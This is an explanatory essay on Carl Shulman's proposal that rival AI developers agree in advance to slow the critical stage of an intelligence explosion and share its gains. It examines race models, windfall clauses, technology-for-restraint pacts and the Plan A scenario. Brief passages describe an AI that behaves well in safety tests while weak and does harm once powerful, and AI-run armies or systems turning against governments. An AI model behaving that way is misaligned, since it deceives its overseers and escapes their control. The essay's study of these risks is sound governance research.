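# Carl Shulman's proposal to agree in advance how the gains from an intelligence explosion are shared

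## What did Shulman propose, and where?

Carl Shulman proposed that rival states or companies, instead of racing to build AI that can take over AI research, agree to slow the most dangerous stage of the work and share the gains. Under a *pre-agreed division*, they fix the shares before anyone has won, so each knows what it will get even if a rival gets there first.

Shulman writes about the long-run effects of advanced AI, in papers on arms control, human minds copied into software, and races between AI developers. He has given much of the detail in long podcast interviews.

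Shulman's proposal to share the gains appears in one clause of a short 2011 text he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and in one hypothetical example from a 2024 interview. Neither passage covers how large the shares should be or when the parties should set them. Most of the surrounding argument comes from Shulman's other writing and remarks about races, and readers have to supply some of it themselves.

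### Why a few months' lead could matter so much

An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI systems speed up technological progress enormously by doing AI research. They design better successors, which design the next generation faster, and progress in other technologies speeds up too.

How much AI can speed up research depends on how much of the work still needs people. If people must do a fraction *h* of the research, and AI systems finish the rest in almost no time, research runs at most 1/*h* times as fast as before. Automating half of the work only doubles the pace. The limit rises to twenty times the old pace when people do a twentieth of the work, and to a hundred times when they do a hundredth. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, compare this to Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a computation can be sped up. (AGI, or artificial general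 intelligence, is AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of tasks.) They warn that slow early progress could give a false impression of safety.

The *leader* is the party ahead in AI development, and a *laggard* is a party behind it. For example, if the leader's research starts to run at twenty times its old pace and the laggard reaches the same point six months later, the leader will have made ten years of progress at the old pace in those six months. In their 2011 extended abstract for the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, Shulman and Armstrong describe such a laggard as "many technological generations behind".

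They see the military danger here rather than in drones or other automated weapons. A state with slightly worse drones can still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack. A single generation of technology is unlikely to give a decisive advantage over the last, but many generations at once might, and the leader could then perhaps disarm a nuclear-armed rival without suffering retaliation.

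The nuclear record suggests that a leader could have months to itself. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, three to eight years apart, even though the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it.

In a *winner-take-all race*, the first to succeed gets all the gains. Shulman and Armstrong say only that an AI race may be like this. It depends on whether the leader advances faster than its technology spreads to others. Robin Hanson, an economist whose growth model Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, thinks AI might make the economy double in months rather than years, but he expects something closer to another Industrial Revolution than to a catastrophe. If Hanson is right, those who fall behind may still do fairly well through trade and imitation, and a promise to share the gains would make less difference.

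### From arms control to shared benefits

Shulman's first paper on the subject, *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), addressed the argument that regulating AI must fail because jurisdictions compete. Some writers wanted regulation to slow AI down until people could make it safe. Others replied that if one country held its researchers back, another would do the work, and the first would lose its lead for nothing. Some of these critics cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation as a precedent. Shulman set out considerations that make AI different from the nuclear case.

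Sotala and Yampolskiy report two of these. Early AI systems could sift mass surveillance data, making it easier to verify that nobody was secretly building something more advanced. World leaders might also cooperate more than they usually do, because AGI would upset the international order more than anything before it.

The second point has its critics. Mark Gubrud argues that automation could make countries more self-reliant and so less inclined to cooperate. James Miller goes further and imagines a state that is losing the race launching a nuclear first strike, because it thinks coming first is worth even the loss of most of its own population. Fear of AI can drive states apart as well as together, then, and that is a reason to want an agreement that offers its members something besides relief from fear. Neither the abstract of the 2009 paper nor the survey's account of it mentions sharing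 the gains, however. (Some later papers name Armstrong as a co-author. Bibliographic records, including the one in the survey, credit Shulman alone, and the mistake probably comes from the joint text of 2011.)

Shulman and Armstrong do discuss sharing the gains in their joint text. They compare a race to an intelligence explosion with the race to the atomic bomb and find three differences. Two of these make an agreement more valuable, and the other makes it harder to reach.

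An intelligence explosion offers a bigger prize than the nuclear monopoly the United States held from 1945 to 1949. Keeping that monopoly would have been very expensive and killed many people, whereas the leader after an intelligence explosion could make its monopoly permanent with much less expense and loss of life. Any state that distrusts its rivals with that much power, or wants the power for itself, has a strong incentive to push ahead. Even if the technology works as intended, Shulman and Armstrong worry about how such a victory might end, and they mention permanent totalitarianism as one possibility.

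Building the technology is itself also dangerous. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their calculations suggested this was extremely unlikely. So there is little historical evidence on whether leaders would delay gaining a decisive military advantage because of a substantial risk of global catastrophe, a choice they may face with AI. A system could behave well in safety tests while it is weak and cause great harm once it is powerful. More computing power would speed up progress by letting AI systems think faster or run in more copies, but people could then no longer follow in detail what the systems were doing.

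Shulman and Armstrong think it "very probable" that developers could avoid these risks if they had plenty of time and worked together carefully. A race takes that time away. A disaster would hit everybody while the benefits of coming first go to one party, so each competitor has a reason to accept more risk than would be good for all of them together. The states with the rosiest view of the danger, or the least concern about it, are the likeliest to end up in front. (The abstract announces a mathematical model of this, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, later published.)

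The case for a slowdown depends heavily on that "very probable". Someone who thinks extra time would hardly reduce the risk has much less reason to make sacrifices for a slowdown, though perhaps still some reason to want the gains shared widely.

However, an agreement on AI would be harder to check than one on nuclear weapons, because AI research needs skilled people and computers rather than rare materials and large, conspicuous plants. A state that cheats successfully may also become too strong to punish.

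Shulman and Armstrong mention sharing just after explaining why a ban would be so hard to get. AI brings large economic and humanitarian gains as it develops, and superhuman AI could bring far larger ones, in health, wealth and dealing with other dangers such as climate change. Governments would want strong evidence of high near-term risk before giving up those gains. Shulman and Armstrong write that agreements could still be highly beneficial if they averted an arms race and allowed more controlled development, more rigorous safety measures and "sharing of the benefits among all powers".

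That is the whole proposal. The context helps a little, because it presents a deal as the alternative to a ban, so nobody has to renounce the gains. "All powers" is also broader than the few states that might be racing. But Shulman and Armstrong list sharing as one possible benefit of an agreement. They do not argue that a promised share would itself make states less eager to race, which is the more interesting claim and the one the proposal depends on.

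### The interviews of 2023 and 2024

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a podcast interview from June 2023, Patel and Shulman discussed how states might come to build AI-run industries and armies that could later turn against them. Shulman said distrust between states could lead them to do this. The United States, the European Union, Russia and China obviously share an interest in AI not destroying civilisation and overthrowing every human government, but to act on it they would have to give each other credible assurances that they are not racing for advantage. Without such assurances, each must consider that a major power left out of the expansion "would be helpless" against one that had gone through it.

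Shulman adds that a country with a lead of a year or two has room to hold back, but as others catch up, that room shrinks away and the temptation to take risks grows. An agreement could give all the parties the room that otherwise only a country with a comfortable lead has. This last step is a reconstruction, but it fits closely with what Shulman said a year later about the best and worst ways for AI development to go.

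In the interview with Patel, Shulman also extends the worry from states to companies. Several firms within months of each other in AI development face the same choice, and each can reason that holding back achieves little if a competitor will take the risk anyway. Shulman wants governments to step in and stop this. In these answers, he describes the gain from coordination as avoiding disaster and does not discuss how wealth would be shared.

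Shulman raised the idea in 2024, in the second part of an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked how two hostile countries could come to trust the same AI adviser. Shulman thought this would be fairly easy once the technology is mature, because each country could then train its own, but harder early on, when one state or company is well ahead. He described the position of a party that is behind and is considering a deal to apply safety standards to the further development of the leader's AI "and ensure sharing of the proceeds from that". That party has little ability to check the leader's AI for itself, and the leader may not want to hand the AI over, since it provides much of the leader's bargaining power.

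This appears to be Shulman's latest public statement on sharing the gains. It is also the clearest, because it combines safety standards and a division of the gains in a single deal. Shulman uses the deal only as an example to illustrate a problem of trust. He doesn't recommend it at that point or explain what the leader would get from it. Presumably the leader would get the laggard's cooperation, and therefore be under less pressure to hurry.

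Later in the interview, when discussing timing, Shulman does support an international deal. In 2023, one open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, and another ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Shulman agreed with the second letter but not the first. In Shulman's view, delay is most useful when AI is powerful and progress is fastest, when having two years instead of two months for crucial safety work could make an enormous difference. If automation made research twenty times faster, a one-month pause would delay as much progress as a twenty-month pause would have before. Politicians would also find it easier to act once they could see what AI could do.

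An early voluntary pause has drawbacks. The companies most worried about the dangers would stop, which would let the least worried gain on them. Influence would also shift to countries that stayed out. That would narrow the lead of the United States and its allies and leave less margin for safety later, especially if the pause covered large training runs but not the construction of chip factories and data centers.

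Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the best outcome might be "an international deal that can regulate the pace of progress" around the time when AI fully automates AI research. The next best would be a race between large international blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety when it might otherwise have spent two. The worst might be a close race between companies, with everyone free to do as they like. Shulman thought a binding agreement backed by all the great powers was much more suitable than a voluntary pause.

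Waiting until the critical period may leave too little time to negotiate a treaty, a risk that Sotala and Yampolskiy had recorded years before. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt suggested that regulation might need an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes the prospect of AGI obvious to the public. They also noted that full AGI might follow soon afterwards, while a new kind of arms control treaty takes much longer to negotiate. Shulman's support for lighter measures in the meantime, such as a US executive order of the time that required developers to report on the training of powerful models, partly addresses this risk. Negotiating early, with limits that take effect later, would help more. A pre-agreed division would suit this plan because the parties can settle their shares long before there is anything to divide, and while nobody yet knows who will win.

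In the same interview, Shulman makes a remark about democracy that comes closest to addressing how a share would affect the incentives of someone who expects to lose. Democracies avoid coups, Shulman says, when factions expect to do better by following the rules than by breaking them, and part of this is that the side that loses an election does not expect "to be horribly mistreated". By the same logic, a laggard in an AI race who could expect decent treatment from the winner would have less reason to gamble. Shulman is talking about domestic politics, though, and applying the remark to AI races is an inference.

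Shulman's hopes also go beyond money. In the interview, he says he hopes legal and political authority over AI development will reflect several factions and countries, so that no single faction in one country can drag the whole world along.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for the proposal runs roughly as follows. The note after each step says whose it is.

1. Once AI systems can do AI research, technological progress will speed up enormously. *(Shulman, from 2009 on.)*
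2. A lead of months may then become a lead of many technological generations, enough to dominate or disarm everyone else. *(Shulman and Armstrong, with a "may"; Shulman makes a similar point in 2023.)*
3. Hasty development risks a catastrophe for everybody, and more time at the critical stage would lower the risk. *(Shulman and Armstrong; Shulman again in 2024.)*
4. Competitors who are close together and distrust each other will give up safety for speed. *(Shulman and Armstrong; Shulman in 2023 and 2024.)*
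5. If AI goes well, the gains will be so large that even a modest share would leave a party far better off than it is today. *(Reconstruction. Shulman and Armstrong say that the gains could be vast, but do not compare a share of them with the present.)*
6. A party that can count on such a share has less to gain by winning and less to fear from losing, so it has less reason to rush or to cheat. *(Reconstruction, with some support from the remark about elections.)*
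7. The parties can check on one another well enough, and the winner will hand over what it promised. *(An assumption that the argument needs. Shulman treats the checking as a hard and unsolved problem.)*
8. All of them therefore do better to agree on slowing the critical stage and sharing the proceeds than to race. *(Shulman favours a deal on the pace of progress and has twice mentioned sharing as part of an agreement. The inference from steps 5 to 7 is a reconstruction.)*

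## Why would a promised share make a race safer?

A party that can count on a share of the gains would race less hard because losing would be less bad for it. Much of this reasoning follows from "Racing to the Precipice", which Armstrong and colleagues first released as a technical report in 2013. They work out how much risk competitors will take when losing is much worse than winning, though they do not discuss splitting the prize.

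### The race model

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a catastrophe for everybody with probability 1 − *s*.

Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a catastrophe. Enmity measures only how much less a rival's safe victory is worth to a team than its own, so a team that bears its rivals no ill will still has an enmity of 1 if their victory leaves it with nothing.

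Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. When μ is large, capability matters more than skimping on safety, so the race is safer. Lower enmity always makes it safer. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, with μ = 2, their formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe at an enmity of 1 and 23% at an enmity of 0.5. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance is 67%.

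Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can also make a race more dangerous. In the same two-team race at an enmity of 1, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay in front. At low enmity and low μ, however, sharing all the information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. The added risk is a problem for an agreement that relies on inspections, because inspectors looking for cheating may also reveal who is ahead.

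Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. A promise to share the winnings would also reduce enmity.

### A worked example with two teams

The following example puts a division of the gains into the model. It is an illustration, and not a result of Shulman's.

Two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader takes precautions *s*, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own precautions to just under *s* − *D*. It would then win safely with a probability of about *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, it collects the loser's payoff with probability *s*. Let the winner get *w* and the loser *l*. The laggard overtakes when

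(*s* − *D*) × *w* > *s* × *l*, or equivalently *s* > *D* / (1 − *l*/*w*).

Armstrong and colleagues write the same limit as *D*/*e*, where *e* is enmity, so enmity here is 1 − *l*/*w*. The leader can be as careful as *D*/*e* and still win, but if it is any more careful, the laggard will take the risk and pass it.

| Lead *D* | Split (winner/loser) | Leader's safety *s* | Chance of catastrophe | Leader's expected payoff | Laggard's expected payoff |
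|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | all/nothing | 0.2 | 80% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 60/40 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 5/9 to 4/9 | 1 | 0% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | all/nothing | 0.8 | 20% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 to 1/6 | 1 | 0% | 0.83 | 0.17 |

With a lead of 0.2, the leader gains by giving away almost half of the prize, because otherwise there is an 80% chance that nobody gets a prize. If the winner gets five ninths and the loser gets four ninths, the laggard has no reason to overtake, because an 80% chance of five ninths is worth the same as the four ninths it gets by staying behind.

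A small promised share does little to make the race safer. A 90/10 split lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 80% to about 78%, and it barely changes the leader's expected payoff.

With a lead of 0.8, the leader can already take most precautions, and even the best split raises its payoff only from 0.80 to 0.83. The effort of negotiating, or a slight doubt about whether the laggard would keep its word, could easily cancel a gain that small. This is one reason to sign an agreement before anyone is far ahead.

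Whether the leader gains from a deal also depends on the number of rivals. Suppose there are *n* teams, and every team except the leader trails by the same *D* and must get a share large enough to keep it from overtaking. The leader then gains from the deal only if *D* is less than 1/(*n* − 1). With a lead of 0.2 and six teams, it would get 0.2 with or without the deal. Shulman and Armstrong's hope of sharing "among all powers" could therefore require the leader to give up a lot, though powers too far behind to threaten it would not need a share to keep them from racing.

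### Not knowing who will win

The example assumes that everyone knows who is in front. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which covers coordination failures in AI governance, points out that nobody can be sure of winning, and that today's leaders cannot rely on superior resources to stay ahead.

A party in that position has a reason to want a guaranteed share even if sharing did nothing for safety. Suppose a country has an even chance of winning and becoming a hundred times richer, or losing and staying as it is. If it cares equally about every tenfold increase in wealth, the gamble is worth as much to it as becoming ten times richer for certain. A guaranteed half of the gains would make it about fifty times richer, so it would refuse half only if it put its chance of winning above about 85%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is the same as for buying insurance. The argument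 fails if both sides are very confident of winning.

The same attitude to wealth makes a small share more effective in the race model. In the table, half of the prize is worth half as much as all of it. But if a tenth of the gains would satisfy a country at least four fifths as well as nine tenths would, a 90/10 split brings complete safety even when the lead is only 0.2. So whether a modest share is enough depends heavily on how quickly a party stops caring about having more. It probably stops caring fairly quickly about more consumption, but not about more military power.

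*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a different promise to the race model, a windfall clause, under which a firm pledges to donate part of any extremely large profits it makes from AI. The money goes to good causes rather than to the losing firms, so the pledge's effect depends on how much the firms value those causes. A pledge to donate everything removes the enmity completely if firms value donations as highly as their own profits, but if they think donations are worthless, the race stays exactly as dangerous and the winner has less money.

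In their standard case, with two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 2, firms do better by pledging everything than by pledging nothing, as long as donated money keeps at least roughly 60% of its value to them. Bova and colleagues also find that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, including when there are more competitors. This differs from the result for six teams above because every firm can value the same donation to medical research, whereas payments to rivals have to be divided among more firms.

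Bova and colleagues' results partly go against the advice to sign early. They find that firms often have a stronger incentive to sign once they know each other's capabilities, because the winner then has to pledge only as much as full safety requires. They conclude that firms which sign early will rarely want to leave. However, a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity is already taking every precaution, so it would give up part of its gains for nothing in return. In their standard case this happens in about 56% of races. Those leaders would be safe anyway, so within the model they are not a safety concern. But they would also have no reason to share, so anyone who wants the gains spread widely should want them to sign early.

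### What newer models add

The 2013 model lets each team choose only once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) criticises it for leaving out what rivals can observe about each other and how they respond. *Racing to Ruin* models a race that unfolds over time, and finds that when the danger is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals who can either wait and do more safety research or deploy first and take the prize. A catastrophe would hit both of them, whoever caused it, so its size makes no difference when they compare going first with going second. Each may therefore rush to deploy even though it expects deployment to leave it worse off. If the two split the prize equally, neither gains by going first, so they no longer rush.

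A smaller share can be enough to make them wait as long as a planner who cared about both would want. In Tan's formula, the second party needs a third of the prize when the expected loss from catastrophe equals the cost of the investment, and 48% when the loss is ten times the cost. This fits the worked example, where a dangerous race also called for a nearly equal split. But the claim that the size of the disaster deters nobody depends on the assumption that the rival would deploy anyway, and just as dangerously.

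The danger does matter in the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), where two states choose between pausing and racing. A state that wins by racing faces a 15% risk of catastrophe. Unlike the 2013 model, this one allows a state to lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain from a safe win. If two well-informed states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, the paper's values make a mutual pause stable only when the loss from a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the gain from a safe win. If the loser still gets 30% of the value of winning, that threshold falls to 0.8 times. As the gap between the states grows, the one behind becomes harder to satisfy, which is another argument for signing an agreement while they are close.

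*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies whose systems increasingly do the research. At full speed, the critical period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes that figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. In the starting case, the winner gets half of the industry's value and the companies divide the rest equally. When Gan cuts the winner's prize to a quarter of the value, the companies put much less computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%.

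Removing the reward for speed lowers the risk to 12%. A common speed limit that maximises the companies' joint payoff lowers it to 6%, because without one, each company still ignores most of the danger that its speed creates for the others. In this model, sharing therefore reduces the risk a lot, but an agreement on pace can reduce it further. Shulman's proposal includes both.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes that companies share computing power and data during the race, through an intermediary whose fee covers the added risk of faster progress. Companies would then benefit before anyone had won, and would depend less on a future winner's generosity.

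### What if the prize is power?

A state may be racing for security or supremacy rather than money, and two rivals cannot divide dominance over each other as they can divide money. In the forum discussion *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, James Miller writes that an obedient superintelligence would give a country "control of everything".

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares the value a state puts on winning with the value it puts on the balance of power it keeps by cooperating. Suppose losing is worth nothing, a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a state that breaks the agreement has an even chance of winning if the race ends safely. Cheating is then the better choice only if the state values winning more than 2.5 times as much as cooperating. If slow detection raises the cheating state's chance of winning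 to 90%, the threshold falls to about 1.4 times. A state that badly wants supremacy could easily exceed either threshold.

The best reply is that states often want supremacy because they are afraid of somebody else having it. Two rivals can both be secure from conquest, even though they cannot both be dominant. A frightened state would value the promise mainly as a guarantee that the winner will leave it independent and able to defend itself, with money as an extra. Shulman's remark that the losers of an election do not expect horrible treatment is about this kind of security. A share of the proceeds probably won't change the mind of a government that wants dominance for its own sake.

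Some parties race because they think they are more careful than their rivals. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium" and finds it in public statements by the heads of several AI companies. The premium equals the harm a catastrophe would do multiplied by how much safer a party thinks it is than its rival. It therefore grows with the danger, so the people most worried about AI can have the strongest reason to hurry. Splitting the money equally does not remove it. Common safety standards would help if each side could see that the other was meeting them. Shulman's 2024 example combines such standards with sharing.

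### What if a party thinks the risk is small?

The leader in the worked example gives up a lot because it faces an 80% chance of disaster. If a team with no precautions caused a catastrophe only 10% of the time and nothing else changed, a leader with a lead of 0.2 would face an 8% risk under winner-take-all stakes and expect a payoff of 0.92. To make complete safety possible, it would have to give the laggard almost half, which would reduce its payoff to 0.51, so it would be foolish to agree.

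In other models too, sharing matters less when the danger is low. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI. If the risk is low, they race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Gan also repeats the calculation with a 25% risk at full speed and finds that competition for the prize explains less than half of the gap between racing and a common speed limit, averaged over two ways of measuring its contribution. With a 75% risk, it explains about two thirds.

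A party that dismisses the risk might still sign as insurance against losing, but a leader confident of winning has no such motive. More evidence of danger could change its mind. Roussel and colleagues point to opinion polls, expert statements and new government institutes as signs that states are taking the danger more seriously. But convincing evidence, such as an "AGI Sputnik", may come late, and by then one party may be well ahead. The parties may therefore have only a short time when they believe in the danger and still don't know who will win. An early agreement could tie its limits to particular warning signs.

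### Would anyone still try hard?

If a company has to give away half of its winnings, it may invest less. The 2013 model cannot address this because it fixes each team's capability in advance. In Gan's model, halving the winner's prize cuts the share of computing power that goes into making AI more capable from 50% to about 8%, and the critical period lasts about 29 months instead of 18. People would wait almost a year longer for new medicines and other benefits that the AI might bring.

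Whether that is a good trade depends on the risk. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model developers who can move faster by skipping safety steps. If skipping them makes development one and a half times as fast and the risk of disaster is below a third, the group as a whole does better when developers skip them, and punishing everyone who does so makes the group worse off. That threshold is far too high for a global catastrophe, since a disaster in this model wipes out only the gains of those who took the risk. But the general point is sound, and Han and colleagues get better results when developers can choose whether to commit to safety and are punished only for breaking their word. An advance agreement on sharing the gains could work similarly. It could also apply only to gains far beyond ordinary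 profits, leaving normal competition alone.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, raise a different doubt. Being first may not be worth much, and AI development may be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line. If being first is worth little, there is less racing for a promised share to reduce. Without a finish line, the parties would need to share income over many years, and a laggard might keep investing in the hope of leading later.

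Negotiating over shares could itself cause some racing. In the worked example, a laggard that trails by 0.8 needs only a sixth of the prize to stay put, while one that trails by 0.2 needs four ninths. If the parties expect shares to depend on how close each is to winning, every laggard has a reason to catch up before the talks begin. They could avoid this by tying shares to something that racing doesn't change, such as population, but a leader might then be offered less than it expects to get by racing.

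## What would be shared, and with whom?

Shulman speaks only of "benefits" and "proceeds", which could mean money, technology, access to AI systems, or a say in what the winner does with them. Since 2020, other writers have worked out several kinds of deal in much more detail, mostly without starting from his remarks.

| Kind of deal | Who signs | What they share | When the duty begins | What the recipient gives up |
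|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI companies | Part of their profits | When annual profits pass 0.1% of world output | Nothing |
| Technology for restraint | The leader and a laggard | The leader's less dangerous discoveries | At once, for as long as the race could restart | Work on the most dangerous technology |
| Safety coalition | Probably the United States and other states | Money, access to AI, protection | On joining | Freedom to build or spread dangerous AI |
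| Plan A | The United States and China, then others | Research, time to catch up, access to AI, some of the wealth | Research at once, wealth as it arrives | Secret research and unlimited speed |
| Early division of resources | Two or more great powers | Fixed shares of future resources | As the resources arrive | The chance to take everything |

### Part of the profits

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed the pledge that Bova and colleagues later put into the race model. A company's payment depends on its annual pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. The company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. Apple's profits in 2018 were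 about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached 1%, the level they treat as a windfall.

Under the pledge, a company earning 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of its profits. At 10% of world output it would give away about 18%, and the share would approach half only if the company took in a large part of the world's income. In the earlier example with two teams, sharing a tenth of the prize hardly made the race safer, even though that tenth went to the rival.

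O'Keefe and colleagues, however, were more concerned with mass unemployment and extreme inequality than with slowing a race. The recipients give up nothing in return, so the clause gives a rival government no reason to hold back.

It is more useful as an example of how to get companies to sign early. The pledge costs a company little while a windfall looks unlikely, which, according to the report, is also why American company law allows it. In exchange, the company gets goodwill, an easier time hiring researchers, and some protection against seizure by foreign governments whose citizens stand to gain. Small payments start well before the windfall, which makes it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound. States could copy this. Shulman is one of twelve people thanked in the report for comments and other contributions, but that doesn't make the idea his.

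### Technology in return for restraint

The two-team example assumed that the winner pays what it promised. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, explain why a laggard might doubt this. A leader who pays in instalments has less reason to keep paying as its lead grows, because the laggard eventually falls too far behind to race. The laggard can foresee this, so it won't sign. A single advance payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

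They suggest compensating the laggard with knowledge instead. The laggard drops the most dangerous line of research, and in return the leader shares some of its other discoveries. These keep the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a continuing reason to share. The leader might disclose everything it had found up to a certain date, or reveal particular milestones on a schedule. The laggard would avoid repeating the leader's work and mistakes.

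The pact sustains itself only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is the right size. The high-stakes case is a race to *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If coming first is worth a great deal and smaller advances are valuable too, the laggard must be close enough to worry the leader into a deal. But if the laggard is too close, it won't accept one, presumably because its own chance of winning is worth more than anything the leader would share. If smaller advances are worth little, a leader can sometimes persuade a distant laggard to stay out of the race.

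Stafford and Trager take the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and receive help with civilian nuclear energy, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency. About forty countries could build the bomb, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think civilian help is an important part of why so few have, for example in the cases of Egypt and Ukraine, though they acknowledge the worry that it also spread weapons technology. They cite the race model that Shulman co-wrote, but as an example of a model that leaves out changes over time.

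AI is probably harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts. A discovery that improves a medical AI system may also improve one that does AI research. An intelligence explosion could also push the laggard out of the right range within months, and the leader could then stop sharing.

### Benefits for joining a coalition

O'Keefe later turned from companies to states in *Chips for Peace* (2024). It sketches a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members regulate AI for safety at home and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. They share benefits to offset the burden of regulation and to attract new members. The title echoes Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology, so the precedent is again nuclear diplomacy rather than Shulman's work.

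The proposal is mostly *benefit-sharing*, which means giving others money, technology or access to AI, but no say in how anyone develops or uses it. The leader can control how much it gives, for example by offering a model a generation or two behind its best, or one that only does medical research. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can cut off access at any time. It could also add money or a promise of military protection.

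The leader might use these benefits to persuade a state to accept safety rules. It might also use them to persuade a competitor to stop closing the gap, which would give the leader time to be careful. The result would be close to Shulman's second choice, a race between blocs with a clear leader.

A benefit that the leader can easily withdraw gives the recipient little security. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) describes this problem for middle-sized economies. If they depend on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can restrict the service, hold back its best systems or demand unfavorable terms of trade. If they avoid relying on it, they may fall further behind in wealth and military strength.

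### Why money may not be enough

Suppose China gave up its most advanced AI work in return for a tenth of America's income from AI. If the United States then gained an overwhelming military lead, China would rely on American goodwill for both the income and its independence. A larger payment would not solve this as long as the United States could cancel it. China would want something harder to take back, such as its own copies of the models, a veto over how the United States uses its strongest systems, or forces strong enough to deter an attack.

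These are forms of *power-sharing*, which gives others a say in decisions about AI or lasting control over part of the resources it yields. The boundary with benefit-sharing is blurry, because a very large payment that nobody can revoke is also a kind of power.

Sharing power is a bigger sacrifice for the leader than sharing wealth. If its economy grows a hundredfold, the leader can give away a tenth and still be ninety times as rich as before. Growth doesn't make granting a veto any less of a sacrifice, and the other side can use the veto in disputes unrelated to safety. A recipient given AI models or weapons could also turn them against the leader. And if the leader wanted AI for the sake of supremacy, sharing power would defeat that purpose.

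A guarantee of independence may be a less demanding compromise. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from the research group Forethought, favours national sovereignty after AGI as a way to make other countries feel less need to race. The leader would keep control of its own AI but give up the option of dominating everyone else. Whether anyone would believe the guarantee depends on how it would be enforced.

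### Plan A: letting the others catch up

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), also called Plan A, makes its recommendation through a story in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (Scott Alexander, 2026) describes how the two countries move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can audit, then jointly raise a limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them for safety research.

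Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, said in an interview that AI projects should publish basically everything about how they train their models (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Slower progress and open research would let other companies and countries catch up with the frontier. Between the two great powers, the plan mainly divides the ability to build AI, and neither has to hand over winnings afterwards because neither wins the race. Alexander calls this "an enforced tie", which would suit China if it were behind.

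The tie must also cover economic growth. If two equal economies grew at 150% and 100% a year, after a decade the faster one would be about nine times the size of the other and could overpower it. Under the plan, countries therefore limit themselves to doubling their economies once a year.

Other countries get much less. In exchange for following the rules, they get data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future AI wealth, but little or no vote. Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, calls this "a nice gesture" because the United States and China could manage without these countries, and he gives no figure for the share. A country does better if the great powers need something from it. According to *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest that quotes the plan, China puts its new data centers in Canada and America puts its own in Mongolia, so that each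 rival can threaten the other's computers if the deal collapses. The host countries get payments, jobs and a stake in the new AI economy.

In the United States, a citizen's dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. An epilogue and a supplement also divide up space. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, people can sell the claims they receive, so whoever is rich when AGI arrives could permanently own much more of the universe.

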